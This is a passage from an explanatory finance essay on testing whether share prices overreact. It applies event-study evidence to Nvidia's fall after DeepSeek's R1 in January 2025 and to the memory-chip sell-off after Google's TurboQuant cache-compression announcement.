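Shares in AI hardware firms react to the same news on the same day, which makes an effect harder to detect. MacKinlay calculates that if unexplained movements have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a test on one firm detects a true effect of 2 per cent only 17 per cent of the time, while a test on twenty firms detects it 99 per cent of the time. That gain depends on the firms being independent. If ten chip shares each have unexplained movements with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent and the correlation between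 them is 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is 1.9 per cent, rather than 0.8 per cent if they were independent. Ten such firms provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### Does the move reverse?

If investors overreact, prices should on average come part of the way back. De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, tested this on shares listed in New York. At the end of every third year from 1932 to 1977, they picked the 35 best and 35 worst performers of the previous three years and followed both groups for three more. The losers beat the market by 19.6 per cent and the winners lagged it by 5.0 per cent. The gap of 24.6 points was 2.2 standard errors from zero.

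Most of the gap opened in the second and third years. After twelve months it was 5.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The three Januaries accounted for 17.7 of the losers' 19.6 points. One possible cause is that investors sell losing shares in December to reduce their tax bills and the prices recover in January. De Bondt and Thaler doubted this because the losers rose again in later Januaries, up to five years afterwards. They said they had no adequate explanation.

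Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) list the main replies. Ball and Kothari argued in 1989 that a firm becomes riskier as its shares collapse, since its debts stay the same while the owners' stake shrinks. Investors then require a higher return, and the apparent reversal is fair compensation for risk. De Bondt and Thaler had found that losers were less risky than winners, with a β of 1.03 against 1.37, but they measured β over the five years before they formed the groups. Zarowin argued in 1990 that losers did well because they were small firms, and Chopra, Lakonishok and Ritter defended the overreaction account in 1992. The dispute is a case of the joint hypothesis problem, because each side assumes a different fair return.

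Over shorter periods, the answer depends on whether news accompanied the price change. *Stock price reaction to news and no-news* (Chan, 2003) compared shares that had headlines in a given month with shares that had similar returns but no headlines. Prices tended to keep falling after bad news, whereas extreme moves without news tended to reverse.

Savor (2012), in *Stock Returns After Major Price Shocks*, studied 166,470 cases between 1995 and 2009 in which a share's abnormal return exceeded 10 per cent in one day. He counted a move as based on information if an analyst published a recommendation within a day of it, which was true of about a fifth of the moves. Measured by abnormal returns over the next 20 trading days, about 11 per cent of a move without a recommendation reversed, and almost none of a move with one. When he analysed both groups together and allowed for trading volume, moves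 with a recommendation continued slightly in the same direction, but only if the recommendation agreed with that direction. If it disagreed, the price tended to come back.

The simple averages show a much larger rebound after falls. Shares that fell without a report beat their normal return by 7.2 per cent over the next 20 days, compared with 0.7 per cent for shares that fell with one. These averages give each case equal weight, whereas the first estimate gives each trading day equal weight. Since 78 per cent of the cases date from 1998 to 2002 or from 2008 and 2009, the difference between the two results probably means that rebounds were largest when many shares were falling together.

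Savor repeated the test with Chan's headlines in place of analysts' reports. Moves without headlines reversed strongly, but moves with headlines also reversed a little, so analysts' reports were better for identifying moves that lasted. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2013) used software to find stories relevant to a firm, and again found that extreme moves reversed when they occurred on days without such news and continued when they occurred on days with it.

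Share prices usually keep falling slowly after a large fall on real news, so there is little evidence over periods of weeks that such falls go too far. This finding applies only imperfectly to Nvidia. Dozens of analysts follow the company and some comment on any large move, so Savor's marker, analyst comment, would class nearly all of its big moves as informed. Most of his cases also concern news about one firm, whereas news about AI efficiency affects a whole industry.

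### Why one rebound proves little

The three-month returns on a share as volatile as Nvidia's can easily have a standard deviation of 25 per cent. Even if a fall in price was fully justified and the expected return afterwards was zero, the share would still gain 10 per cent or more in the next three months about a third of the time.

Averaging over many episodes reduces the noise. If N price falls are independent, the average return after them has a standard error of 25/√N per cent, so an average reversal of 10 per cent equals two standard errors when N is 25. Even if the true average reversal is 10 per cent, a sample of 25 episodes will fall short of two standard errors half the time. Detecting the reversal four times out of five takes about 49 episodes. With three episodes, the average rebound would have to be 29 per cent to reach two standard errors.

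The same arithmetic shows how much one rebound should change an analyst's opinion. Suppose the analyst thinks a fall is equally likely to have been justified, with an expected return of zero afterwards, or an overreaction, with an expected rebound of 10 per cent. If the share then rises 10 per cent, the probability of overreaction increases from 50 to 52 per cent. If it rises 25 per cent instead, the probability increases to 58 per cent.

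Shorter periods contain less noise. The standard deviation over one week would be about 7 per cent, so two or three episodes might reveal a 10 per cent reversal that took only a week. But the reversals De Bondt and Thaler found took two or three years, and a test covering only the next week would miss them.

The lack of a rebound is weak evidence that a fall in a share's price was justified, because an overreaction may take years to correct, or new information may arrive in the meantime.

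### Was the news already public?

If a price moves on information that investors already had, the move needs another explanation. The best-known case is EntreMed, a small biotechnology company that had never made a profit. On Sunday 3 May 1998 the New York Times ran a front-page story about two EntreMed drugs that shrank tumours in mice. The shares, which had closed at $12.06 on Friday, opened at $85 on Monday and closed at $51.81, adding almost $490 million to the company's market value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. CNN Money's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) noted that the journal Nature had published the research the previous November.

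Newspapers, including the Times, had covered the research five months earlier, and Huberman and Regev's *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001) found no genuinely new information in the May article. Yet the share price closed above $30 on every day of the next three weeks, keeping nearly half of the jump or more. An analyst who looked only for a reversal would have seen a partial correction and might have judged the rest of the rise justified.

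In *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (2011), Tetlock tested whether the pattern is general by measuring how closely each news story's wording matched the previous ten stories about the same firm. Share prices moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, so investors recognised much of the repetition. But the moves on stale stories partly reversed the following week, and the reversals were larger in shares that individual investors traded heavily.

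*When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, by Fedyk and Hodson (2019), extends the test to 17 million articles that appeared on Bloomberg's terminals between 2000 and 2014. Almost half of the articles took at least 80 per cent of their distinct words from recent stories about the same firm. Fedyk and Hodson separated reprints, which copy one earlier story, from recombinations, which combine facts from several. They first asked 41 finance professionals to rate the novelty of headlines about invented companies on a scale of one to seven. Headlines with new facts scored 4.52, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61, although the recombinations and reprints contained the same proportion of old words.

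Share prices also reacted more to articles that recombined known facts than to reprints. If a tenth of a firm's stories were recombinations instead of reprints, its share price moved by an extra 0.13 percentage points the next day, and such moves were more likely to reverse within a week. Over the years, the response to old news in general shrank, while the extra response to recombinations grew. Investors have apparently learned to ignore reprints but not recombinations. Much commentary on AI recombines known facts, for example by comparing a model's published price with a published test score. The effect is too small, though, to explain a fall of 10 per cent.

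The whole market may also respond to old news. Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, found that newspaper stories about already public unemployment figures predicted the S&P 500's return the following week, and that the effect disappeared a week later.

A share price may react late because investors need time to understand the news, just as engineers needed time to assess DeepSeek's R1. To call the later move an overreaction, an analyst has to show that investors had already understood the information and priced it in. This is fairly easy for EntreMed, because ordinary newspapers had already reported the news, but much harder for a paper on memory compression.

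### Do the right firms move in the right direction?

A theory about a piece of news predicts which firms it should help and which it should hurt. MacKinlay gives an example from takeovers. If mergers are profitable because they reduce competition, the shares of both the buyer and the target should rise. If the buyer is paying to gain control, only the target's shares should rise. In 663 takeovers between 1960 and 1985, the average abnormal return was above 20 per cent for targets and 1.14 per cent for buyers, which fits payment for control. The targets' returns alone could not have shown this, because both explanations predict that the target gains.

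The rise in EntreMed's shares looks like an overreaction by this check. Promising cancer drugs from one company are, if anything, bad news for companies developing rival treatments, yet Huberman and Regev found that other biotechnology shares also rose.

For AI hardware, different kinds of news predict different patterns:

| News | Should fall | Should rise or hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs less computing, and use grows little in response | Makers of accelerators, memory and chip-making equipment | Companies that pay for computing |
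| AI needs less computing, and use grows a lot | AI developers that lose their lead | Hardware firms |
| AI needs less memory but as much calculation | Memory makers | Accelerator makers |
| A rival developer catches up using similar hardware | Competing AI developers | Hardware firms |
| Investors want less risk | All risky shares, roughly in proportion to β | Safe government bonds |

With enough firms, a researcher can test such a prediction by relating each firm's abnormal return to its exposure, such as the proportion of its sales that go to data centres. Averaging the abnormal returns of all the firms would be a mistake because gains and losses would cancel.

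An overreaction is hard to tell from a justified fall because a fundamental shock and a panic can hit the same firms. The companies most exposed to AI demand are also the ones that investors bought most enthusiastically, and many people hold them through funds that own the whole group. When those investors leave, the funds sell shares in every firm they hold. A fall of similar size across firms with very different exposures suggests this kind of fund selling. A fall in proportion to exposure is consistent with either explanation, unless investors also sell shares unrelated to the news.

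### Do earnings forecasts change to match?

If a price falls because expected profits have fallen, forecasts of those profits should fall too. If analysts cut their forecasts for all future years by 5 per cent and the share price falls 17 per cent, the cut accounts for a 5 per cent fall. The further 12.6 per cent fall from that lower level must come from a higher discount rate or from mispricing.

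Most published forecasts cover only two or three years, so a fall in a share's price can be justified even if analysts leave next year's figures unchanged. For example, if the first five years of profit make up a fifth of a firm's value and do not change, a 17 per cent fall is justified only if later profits will be 21 per cent lower. Forecasts also follow prices to some extent, because analysts have an incentive to revise targets that suddenly look absurd. Figures that do not come from analysts are better evidence, such as hyperscalers' spending plans, contract prices for memory, and the hourly rent of accelerators.

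Profits reported later provide a firmer test. Savor found that one-day moves accompanied by an analyst's report were more closely related to subsequent earnings surprises than moves without one. When he measured the surprise by the share's response to the next earnings announcement, moves without a report had no relation to it. On average, then, the moves that lasted were also the ones that anticipated earnings.

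Robert Shiller applied the same idea to the whole market in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981). He calculated what a share index would have been worth each year if investors had known all later dividends in advance. Call that value p* and the actual price p. If p is the best forecast of p*, then

p* = p + forecast error

and the error is unrelated to p, since a forecaster who could predict the error would have corrected for it. The variance of p* is therefore the variance of p plus the variance of the error, so p* should vary at least as much as p. Shiller found the opposite in about a century of US data. After he removed the long-run trend, actual prices varied five to thirteen times as much as the values based on dividends.

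According to De Bondt and Thaler, Marsh and Merton replied that Shiller had misdescribed how companies set dividends. Managers dislike cutting dividends, so they raise them slowly when profits jump and hold them steady when profits drop. As a result, dividends over a few decades look much smoother than the value of the firms. Another reply is that discount rates vary. De Bondt and Thaler answered that changes in interest rates should have moved land and house prices in the same way, but did not. Bordalo and colleagues later found that profit forecasts alone can account for the size of market swings, so the dispute is now whether those forecasts are reasonable.

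Shiller's test needs many decades of dividends, so it does not work for a single industry three or four years into a boom. Its results are still a reason not to assume that every large price move reflects an equally large change in prospects.

### Could trading pressure explain it?

Some investors have to trade, whatever they think a share is worth. Others buy a share in such numbers that sellers cannot meet demand at a sensible price. On the Monday after the New York Times story, investors traded 23.5 million EntreMed shares, as Strickland reported on the trade news site BioWorld. That was nearly twice the 12.3 million shares the company had issued. David Steinberg, an analyst who recommended the shares, had a price target of $22.

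Leveraged funds are forced traders whose orders anyone can calculate. Such a fund promises a fixed multiple L of a share's or an index's daily return, and to keep that promise it has to reset its position at the end of each day. A fund with assets A needs a position worth L × A. If the share returns r, the position becomes L × A × (1 + r), while the fund's assets become A × (1 + L × r), so the position it now needs is L × A × (1 + L × r). The difference is what it must trade at the close:

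A × L × (L − 1) × r

A fund with $5 billion and L = 2 starts with a position of $10 billion. After a 10 per cent fall, its assets are worth $4 billion and its position $9 billion. It needs a position of $8 billion, so it sells $1 billion. With L = 3 it would sell $3 billion.

Funds that bet on a fall add to the pressure. For a fund with L = −2, the factor L × (L − 1) is 6, so with the same $5 billion it would also have to sell $3 billion after a 10 per cent fall. Both kinds of fund sell when the price falls and buy when it rises, usually through contracts with banks, which then trade the shares.

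How much this amplifies a fall depends on how easily the market absorbs the orders. If selling $1 billion lowers the price by another 0.5%, the twofold fund must sell a further $50 million, which moves the price very little. The spiral becomes serious only if the funds are large relative to daily trading. New money from investors can also offset the selling. If they put $250 million into the twofold fund after the fall, it has to buy $500 million of exposure, which cancels half of the $1 billion sale.

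Selling pressure of this kind comes late in the trading day, and its effect on the price should fade within days, once other investors have bought what the funds sold. If a share opens 15 per cent lower on Monday morning, end-of-day trading cannot have caused that fall, though it may deepen it by the evening.

### Why wrong prices can last

If a price is plainly wrong, well-informed investors should trade against it until the error disappears. Shleifer and Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why this can fail. Most professional investors manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. When a mispricing grows, the managers who bet against it lose money and their clients withdraw their funds. The managers then have to close their positions just when the opportunity is most attractive.

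Suppose a chip share costs $200 and a fund manager correctly believes it is worth $150. The manager borrows shares worth $100 million and sells them, planning to buy them back for less. Enthusiastic buyers then push the price to $260, and the position has lost $30 million. Clients withdraw their money, and the manager has to buy the shares back at $260, which pushes the price higher still. A year later the share costs $150, but the manager has already taken the loss.

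Buying an undervalued share is easier than short-selling an overvalued one, because the buyer doesn't have to borrow shares and can't lose more than the price paid. Prices should therefore overshoot upwards more often than downwards. Savor found some support for this. Jumps of more than 10 per cent outnumbered falls of that size by 37 per cent, and moves without an analyst's report accounted for the whole difference. He suggests that obstacles to short selling may be responsible. If the same holds for AI hardware firms, their rallies are more likely to be overreactions than their sudden falls.

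## Did the market overreact to DeepSeek in January 2025?

Past price shocks suggest that when a share price falls suddenly on real news, as Nvidia's did on 27 January 2025, the fall usually lasts. But a year later Nvidia's shares were 58 per cent above their close on the day of the fall, and many commentators had decided that investors had panicked. By late November 2026 the shares had lost more than half of that gain and cost about the same as on the Friday before the fall.

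### From the V3 report to the fall

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model called V3 on 26 December 2024. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Software developers noticed at once. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *DeepSeek v3* that training had taken about 2.8 million accelerator-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. Chip investors seemed unconcerned, and Nvidia's shares closed at a record on 6 January.

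On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and science. According to Taboga, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any company could run the model on its own machines.

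On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store (Zhao, 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). Investors sold shares the next day.

| Date | Nvidia share price | Change since Friday 24 January | Change since Monday 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | $143 | | |
| 27 January 2025 | $118 | −17% | |
| 28 January 2025 | $129 | −10% | +9% |
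| 3 February 2025 | $116 | −19% | −2% |
| January 2026 | about $187 | +31% | +58% |
| Late November 2026 | $146 | +2% | +23% |

New US tariffs pushed Nvidia's shares below $100 in April 2025. The shares passed their January record in June, and the company's market capitalisation reached $5 trillion that autumn.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the hours that 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 accelerators spent on the final training run, about 57 days if all of them ran continuously, by an assumed rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour. It warned in the V3 report that this sum excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* stressed that the public had read more into the figure than DeepSeek claimed. The research firm SemiAnalysis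 estimated that the training run was only a small part of the total bill, according to Heise's *DeepSeek*.

The figure is also for V3, not R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, which cost about $294,000 in computing, according to a later peer-reviewed account.

The American figures that commentators compared with DeepSeek's also covered only computing for training, so the omissions do not make the comparison unfair. It is unfair because the figures assume different prices per accelerator-hour. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1, thirty times DeepSeek's figure, but Llama used only eleven times as many accelerator-hours. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 would have cost about $62 million.

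The omitted costs matter for forecasting chip sales because developers also buy accelerators for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Some researchers also doubted the number of chips. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, reports that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, claimed DeepSeek had secretly obtained access to 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 accelerators. If Wang was right, the news was much less threatening to Nvidia.

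The price of running R1 was better evidence of efficiency, because other companies could download the model and measure the cost of serving it. But OpenAI's $60 price included a profit margin, and cutting a rival's margin does not reduce the need for chips. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, cost less than five times as much as R1.

### Which shares fell

Taboga compares closing prices on Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, without adjusting for the market's movement or other company news. The Apple and power company figures below come from *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), which covers the same day.

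| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −17.0%, world semiconductor index −12.0%, PHLX Semiconductor Index −9.1% |
| Large technology companies | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.3% |
| Power producers and equipment | Vistra −28%, GE Vernova −21.5%, Constellation −20.8% |
| Broad US indices | Nasdaq 100 −3.0%, S&P 500 −1.5% |

The PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX) is the most quoted index of US-listed chip stocks. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as far as the market, their abnormal return was about −14 per cent, which is far too large to be due to chance.

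The share price moves fit news that AI needs less computing. Shares in equipment sellers fell, while those in several of the largest buyers rose or barely moved. Alphabet sells access to its own leading models and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's, so a cheap rival could hurt both. Large US companies with low valuations gained 1.7 per cent, so investors were not avoiding risk in general.

Investors also distinguished between electricity companies. Vistra and Constellation, which run power stations and sell much of their output at market prices, fell, as did the turbine maker GE Vernova. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power, whose earnings depend more on regulators, rose. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reveals how badly AI needs energy* (2025) reports that Kinder Morgan, a gas pipeline company that had cited data centres in its growth forecasts, fell 9 per cent. Century Aluminum fell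 15 per cent because investors had hoped that its idle smelter in Kentucky, which had more than 500 megawatts of power capacity, would become a data centre. Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* describes how the news also affected data-centre owners and uranium miners in Australia.

The sizes of these falls are harder to justify than their direction. Vistra supplies homes and factories as well as data centres, yet its shares fell much further than those of Nvidia, which depends on AI for most of its revenue. One explanation is that new data centres can raise the price of electricity for every customer, so a power producer's profits may be very sensitive to them. The other is that enthusiasm had pushed these shares too high. Reuters' *US power stocks plummet as DeepSeek raises data center demand doubts* (2025) reports that power producers had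 been among the biggest winners in the S&P 500 in 2024, on hopes of demand from data centres. Investors who had bought on those hopes had reason to sell on Monday, when DeepSeek put that demand in doubt.

### Event studies of R1

If cheaper AI takes profit from chip makers, some of that profit should reach the companies that use AI. Zhao tested this on US-listed firms, leaving out AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Zhao measured each firm's exposure by counting how often its managers and analysts used words related to generative AI in earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, firms in the more exposed half gained 1.2 per cent relative to the rest, after allowing for standard risk factors. Zhao estimates that this was worth about $200 billion across the 733 more exposed firms, roughly a third of what Nvidia's shareholders lost in a day.

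The gain was larger for firms short of money and for firms with secrets to protect, because the latter can run an open model on their own computers. The gain did not reverse over the following month, and analysts raised their forecasts for the exposed firms. When Zhao repeated the test with words about tariffs instead of AI, the effect disappeared.

The AI developers and hardware suppliers that Zhao set aside had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent. This was a much smaller fall than Nvidia's, partly because the window includes the rally after the Stargate announcement and the rebound on 28 January. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), another event study, also finds a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor shares.

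Chinese shares reacted differently. Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* measured the returns of 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China against the CSI 300, an index of large companies. From the release date to ten trading days later, their average abnormal return was 5.9 per cent. For the 38 companies that supply computing, such as makers of chips and servers, it was 15.1 per cent, rising to 28.7 per cent after twenty days. For the 99 companies that apply AI, it was 4.9 per cent at first and minus 1.4 per cent after twenty days.

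If Chinese investors had thought that AI would need less computing everywhere, the computing suppliers' shares should have fallen. These investors may instead have expected Chinese companies to run DeepSeek's models on Chinese equipment, which could shrink Nvidia's market and enlarge that of its Chinese rivals.

Li's averages depend heavily on the benchmark, however. When the benchmark is the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, the ten-day gain shrinks from 5.9 to 1.1 per cent, and the twenty-day result changes from a gain of 3.6 per cent to a loss of 4.2 per cent. Li treats the CSI 1000 results as confirmation, but a result that changes sign with the benchmark does not show that the release raised these firms' value. Li also overstates the precision of the results by counting each firm once for every day in the window, which turns 152 firms into 1,672 observations even though all of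 them were reacting to one event.

New AI models are normally good news for AI-related shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranked firms' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter. Around releases by leading developers, the most exposed firms' shares beat those of the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days, or 0.9 per cent after adjusting for risk. R1 had the opposite effect on chip shares, which suggests investors were responding to its low cost or open weights and not just to another advance in AI.

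Open weights alone seem to have little effect on share prices. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 23 open releases with 24 closed ones. US technology shares appeared to do worse around the open releases, but the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

### Was the news already public?

By 27 January, DeepSeek's training cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week. Professional investors had known about R1 all that time, and Axios' *How retail traders won the Nvidia rout on Monday* (2025) questioned why they would wait a week to sell. Hedge funds, however, had significantly reduced their exposure between 17 and 24 January, according to Goldman Sachs data cited in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slowed US AI bets ahead of DeepSeek emergence*.

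The main change over the weekend was how many people were paying attention. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about five families of AI models in seventeen communities on the social network Bluesky. Discussion of DeepSeek peaked around R1's release, at a higher level than any other family reached up to August 2026, then fell to a low, flat level. The app's popularity was new information, but it showed that people liked a free chatbot, not that training needed fewer chips. The popular story that DeepSeek had built R1 for about $6 million also combined R1's test scores with V3's training cost. Fedyk and Hodson found that price moves on such recombined old news tend to reverse, although the moves they measured were tiny by comparison.

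The delay fits poorly with the semi-strong form of market efficiency, but a late price move is not necessarily an overreaction. If the V3 report justified a lower price for Nvidia, the shares were overpriced from 26 December until Monday's fall corrected the error. EntreMed's investors showed no sign of having overlooked the old news, but Nvidia's record share price on 6 January suggests that chip investors had ignored V3 or judged it unimportant.

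### The rebound and its end

On Tuesday 28 January Nvidia's shares rose 8.7 per cent, recovering about two-fifths of Monday's loss. The standard deviation assumed earlier, 25 per cent over three months, implies a typical daily movement of about 3 per cent. A rebound this large suggests that Monday's closing price partly reflected hurried selling. But the gain had disappeared by the following Monday, after President Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Prices can also swing widely in both directions for days after a shock.

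The one-year gain of 58 per cent is weaker evidence of overreaction than it looks, because returns vary much more over a year than over a shorter period. If the fall was fully justified and investors could then expect a return of 12 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 50 per cent, a gain of 58 per cent or more would still happen nearly one time in five.

The result also depends on the end date. An investor who bought Nvidia shares at Monday's close and held them until late November 2026 earned about 12 per cent a year before dividends, almost exactly the 11.8 per cent cost of capital that Damodaran assigned to Nvidia in the week of the fall. An investor who bought on the Friday before earned little more than 1 per cent a year. On these figures, Monday's price was about right and Friday's was too high. But Damodaran thought investors were wrong about Nvidia in November 2026 too,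 and if he was right, that month's price is a poor guide to whether either earlier price was correct.

### The fall in profits that 17 per cent implies

If the discount rate and later growth stay the same, a 17 per cent fall is justified when expected profits are 17 per cent lower in every future year. Under Damodaran's formula, with his later inputs for a mature Nvidia, the company needed yearly revenue of about $338 billion and profit of $179 billion to justify Friday's market capitalisation of almost $3.5 trillion. To justify Monday's $2.9 trillion, it needed revenue of $281 billion and profit of $149 billion. Investors had therefore lowered the yearly profit they expected by about $30 billion.

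A delay could have the same effect. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the value falls by 17 per cent if every payment to shareholders arrives about two years and two months late.

A higher discount rate probably explains little of the fall. Björkegren found that long-term US bond yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release. If the cost of equity rose by the same amount and growth did not change, a mature Nvidia would lose only 2 per cent of its value.

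Analysts did not revise their estimates by that much. About a week after the fall, their average twelve-month target for Nvidia's shares was $175, against a price of $116, according to *Nvidia ETF Tops Inflows in Wake of Big Drop in Stock Price*. The shares traded at about $187 a year later, close to the target, but analysts' targets are usually above the current price and slow to change. Damodaran, however, cut his forecast of AI chip sales in 2035 by 40 per cent.

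Customers' spending is better evidence, and it did not fall. Around the time of the sell-off, Bloomberg's research arm thought big technology companies might spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2025. A year later, forecasts for four of them totaled about $475 billion for 2026. Nvidia's revenue also grew faster than was needed to justify its share price either before or after the sell-off. Assuming the company took five years to reach maturity, Friday's price implied annual revenue of about $474 billion by January 2030, and Monday's about $393 billion. By October 2026, its sales were already running at $463 billion a year.

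### Who bought and who sold

Investors traded almost 800 million Nvidia shares on 27 January, worth just under $100 billion, the company's highest daily trading value ever. Masoni (2025) reports in *Retail investors bought record amount of Nvidia stock in DeepSeek rout* that Vanda Research, which tracks individual investors' trades, estimated their net purchases at $562.2 million, the most since its records began in 2014. Institutions were therefore net sellers.

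Net purchases by individual investors were only about 0.6 per cent of the day's trading, so most trades must have taken place between institutions that disagreed about the price. Headlines about institutions dumping shares on the public therefore exaggerate what happened. Individual investors did not start the panic, and their buying was too small to stop the fall.

Forced selling by leveraged funds cannot explain much either. A $5 billion fund that promises twice Nvidia's daily return has to sell about $1.7 billion of exposure after a 17 per cent fall, which is less than 2 per cent of that day's trading. Such funds also trade near the close, but Monday's average price of $120.95 was already 15 per cent below Friday's close, and the shares closed only 2 per cent below that average. Nasdaq 100 futures were down almost 2.5 per cent before US trading opened, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek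 shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025), and the index ended the day down 3.0 per cent.

The largest of these funds lost 34 per cent on Monday, then attracted more than $1.8 billion of new money in a week. This required it to buy more than $3.6 billion of exposure to Nvidia. Anyone who bought Nvidia shares at Monday's average price was 6.5 per cent ahead on Tuesday evening, but the fund's new investors were losing money by the following Monday.

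Published data do not show which institutions sold or why. Some may have been reducing positions bought with borrowed money, and others may have changed their forecasts.

### Overreaction or a losing bet

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction". Reinicke, in *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, cites the recovery in Nvidia's shares and the rise in spending by hyperscalers as support for this view. Investors did not know either fact on the day the shares fell, so these facts do not show that the fall was unreasonable given the information available then.

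If demand for Nvidia's chips were permanently 40 per cent lower, the company's value would fall by about 40 per cent. An investor who gave this no chance on Friday and a 43 per cent chance on Monday would have cut the price by roughly 17 per cent. That investor would have been less pessimistic than Damodaran, a respected valuation expert, whose central case was a market 40 per cent smaller. The investor would still have seen a 57 per cent chance that demand would hold up, as it did.

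Objections made at the time deserve more weight than those made a year later. *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff* (McKenna, 2025) reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, cited the Jevons paradox on Monday, and that Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, wrote that markets were "getting it wrong" for the same reason. Both had spent their careers selling computing, but Kahn gave a more specific reason the same day. Reasoning models such as R1 give better answers when they use more computing, so the model that frightened investors also created new demand for chips. Colello, at Morningstar, added that demand for accelerators still exceeded supply, so customers could use any savings to do more with the same chips.

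Investors could have known all this on 27 January, and it makes a 43 per cent chance of permanently lower demand look too high. McKenna also quotes Angelo Zino, an analyst at CFRA Research, who said on Tuesday that the direction of the moves made sense but perhaps not their size. That judgement fits Nvidia reasonably well and Vistra better. The size of the overreaction in Nvidia's shares depends on whether they were fairly priced before the fall. By Morningstar's estimate of fair value, Friday's $143 was about 10 per cent too high and Monday's $118 about 9 per cent too low.

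## How did prices respond to later news of cheaper or rival AI?

Fourteen months after the DeepSeek fall, investors again sold chip shares on news that AI could run on less hardware. On 24 March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a method for compressing part of what an AI model holds in memory, and shares in memory makers dropped over the following days. Chip shares fell again in July around the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The TurboQuant news concerned the need for memory, while the K3 news mainly concerned competition between AI developers. If investors can distinguish between the two, different firms' shares should have fallen each time.

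### What TurboQuant compresses

The KV cache is the working memory a model reads to generate each new token. It grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Operators commonly store each number in the cache in 16 bits, while TurboQuant needs about 3.

The software described in *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) treats a list of numbers from the cache as an arrow in space and rotates it at random. The rotated numbers follow a known bell-shaped pattern, whatever the text was about, so the software can round each one to the nearest point on a grid worked out in advance. Rounding alone would distort the comparisons the model makes when it looks back at earlier text, so the method uses one of its bits per number to correct that. It works on an existing model without retraining.

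TurboQuant compresses the cache but does not shrink the model's weights, the memory used in training, or most of the calculation behind each token. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model used in Google's tests, take up about 16 gigabytes, and the cache for one text of 100,000 tokens takes another 13. Storing each number in the cache in 3 bits cuts the cache to about 2.5 gigabytes, which lowers total memory by a little over a third. Ten people working with texts of that length at once would share one copy of the weights, so the saving would rise to about 72 per cent.

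Press reports overstated Google's claims for TurboQuant. Schussler's *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt* said the method cut the memory needed to run a language model at least sixfold and lowered the cost of training. Google had claimed a sixfold cut only in the cache, which a model uses when answering rather than in training. Schussler also quotes Shawn Kim, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, as saying that TurboQuant makes running AI eight times faster. Google's announcement, *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026), reports a gain of up to eight times for one step of the calculation, compared with using 32-bit numbers.

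### A paper eleven months old

Zandieh and colleagues had posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 28 April 2025. It already reported compressing the cache more than fivefold while the model still found every fact hidden in long test documents. A fivefold cut leaves 20 per cent of the cache and a sixfold cut leaves 17 per cent, so the headline figure of March 2026 represented a further reduction of about three percentage points from the result published eleven months earlier.

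Compressing the cache was an even older idea, and the paper cites nine earlier methods for storing it in fewer bits. An operator who already used 4 bits would save only a quarter of the memory by moving to 3. The paper also proves that, for the hardest inputs, TurboQuant's error is at most about 2.7 times the theoretical minimum. Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter, so even a perfect method could save only about 0.7 of a bit more per number on such inputs. Methods that exploit regularities in real text could do better, but investors had little reason to fear a long series of sixfold cuts.

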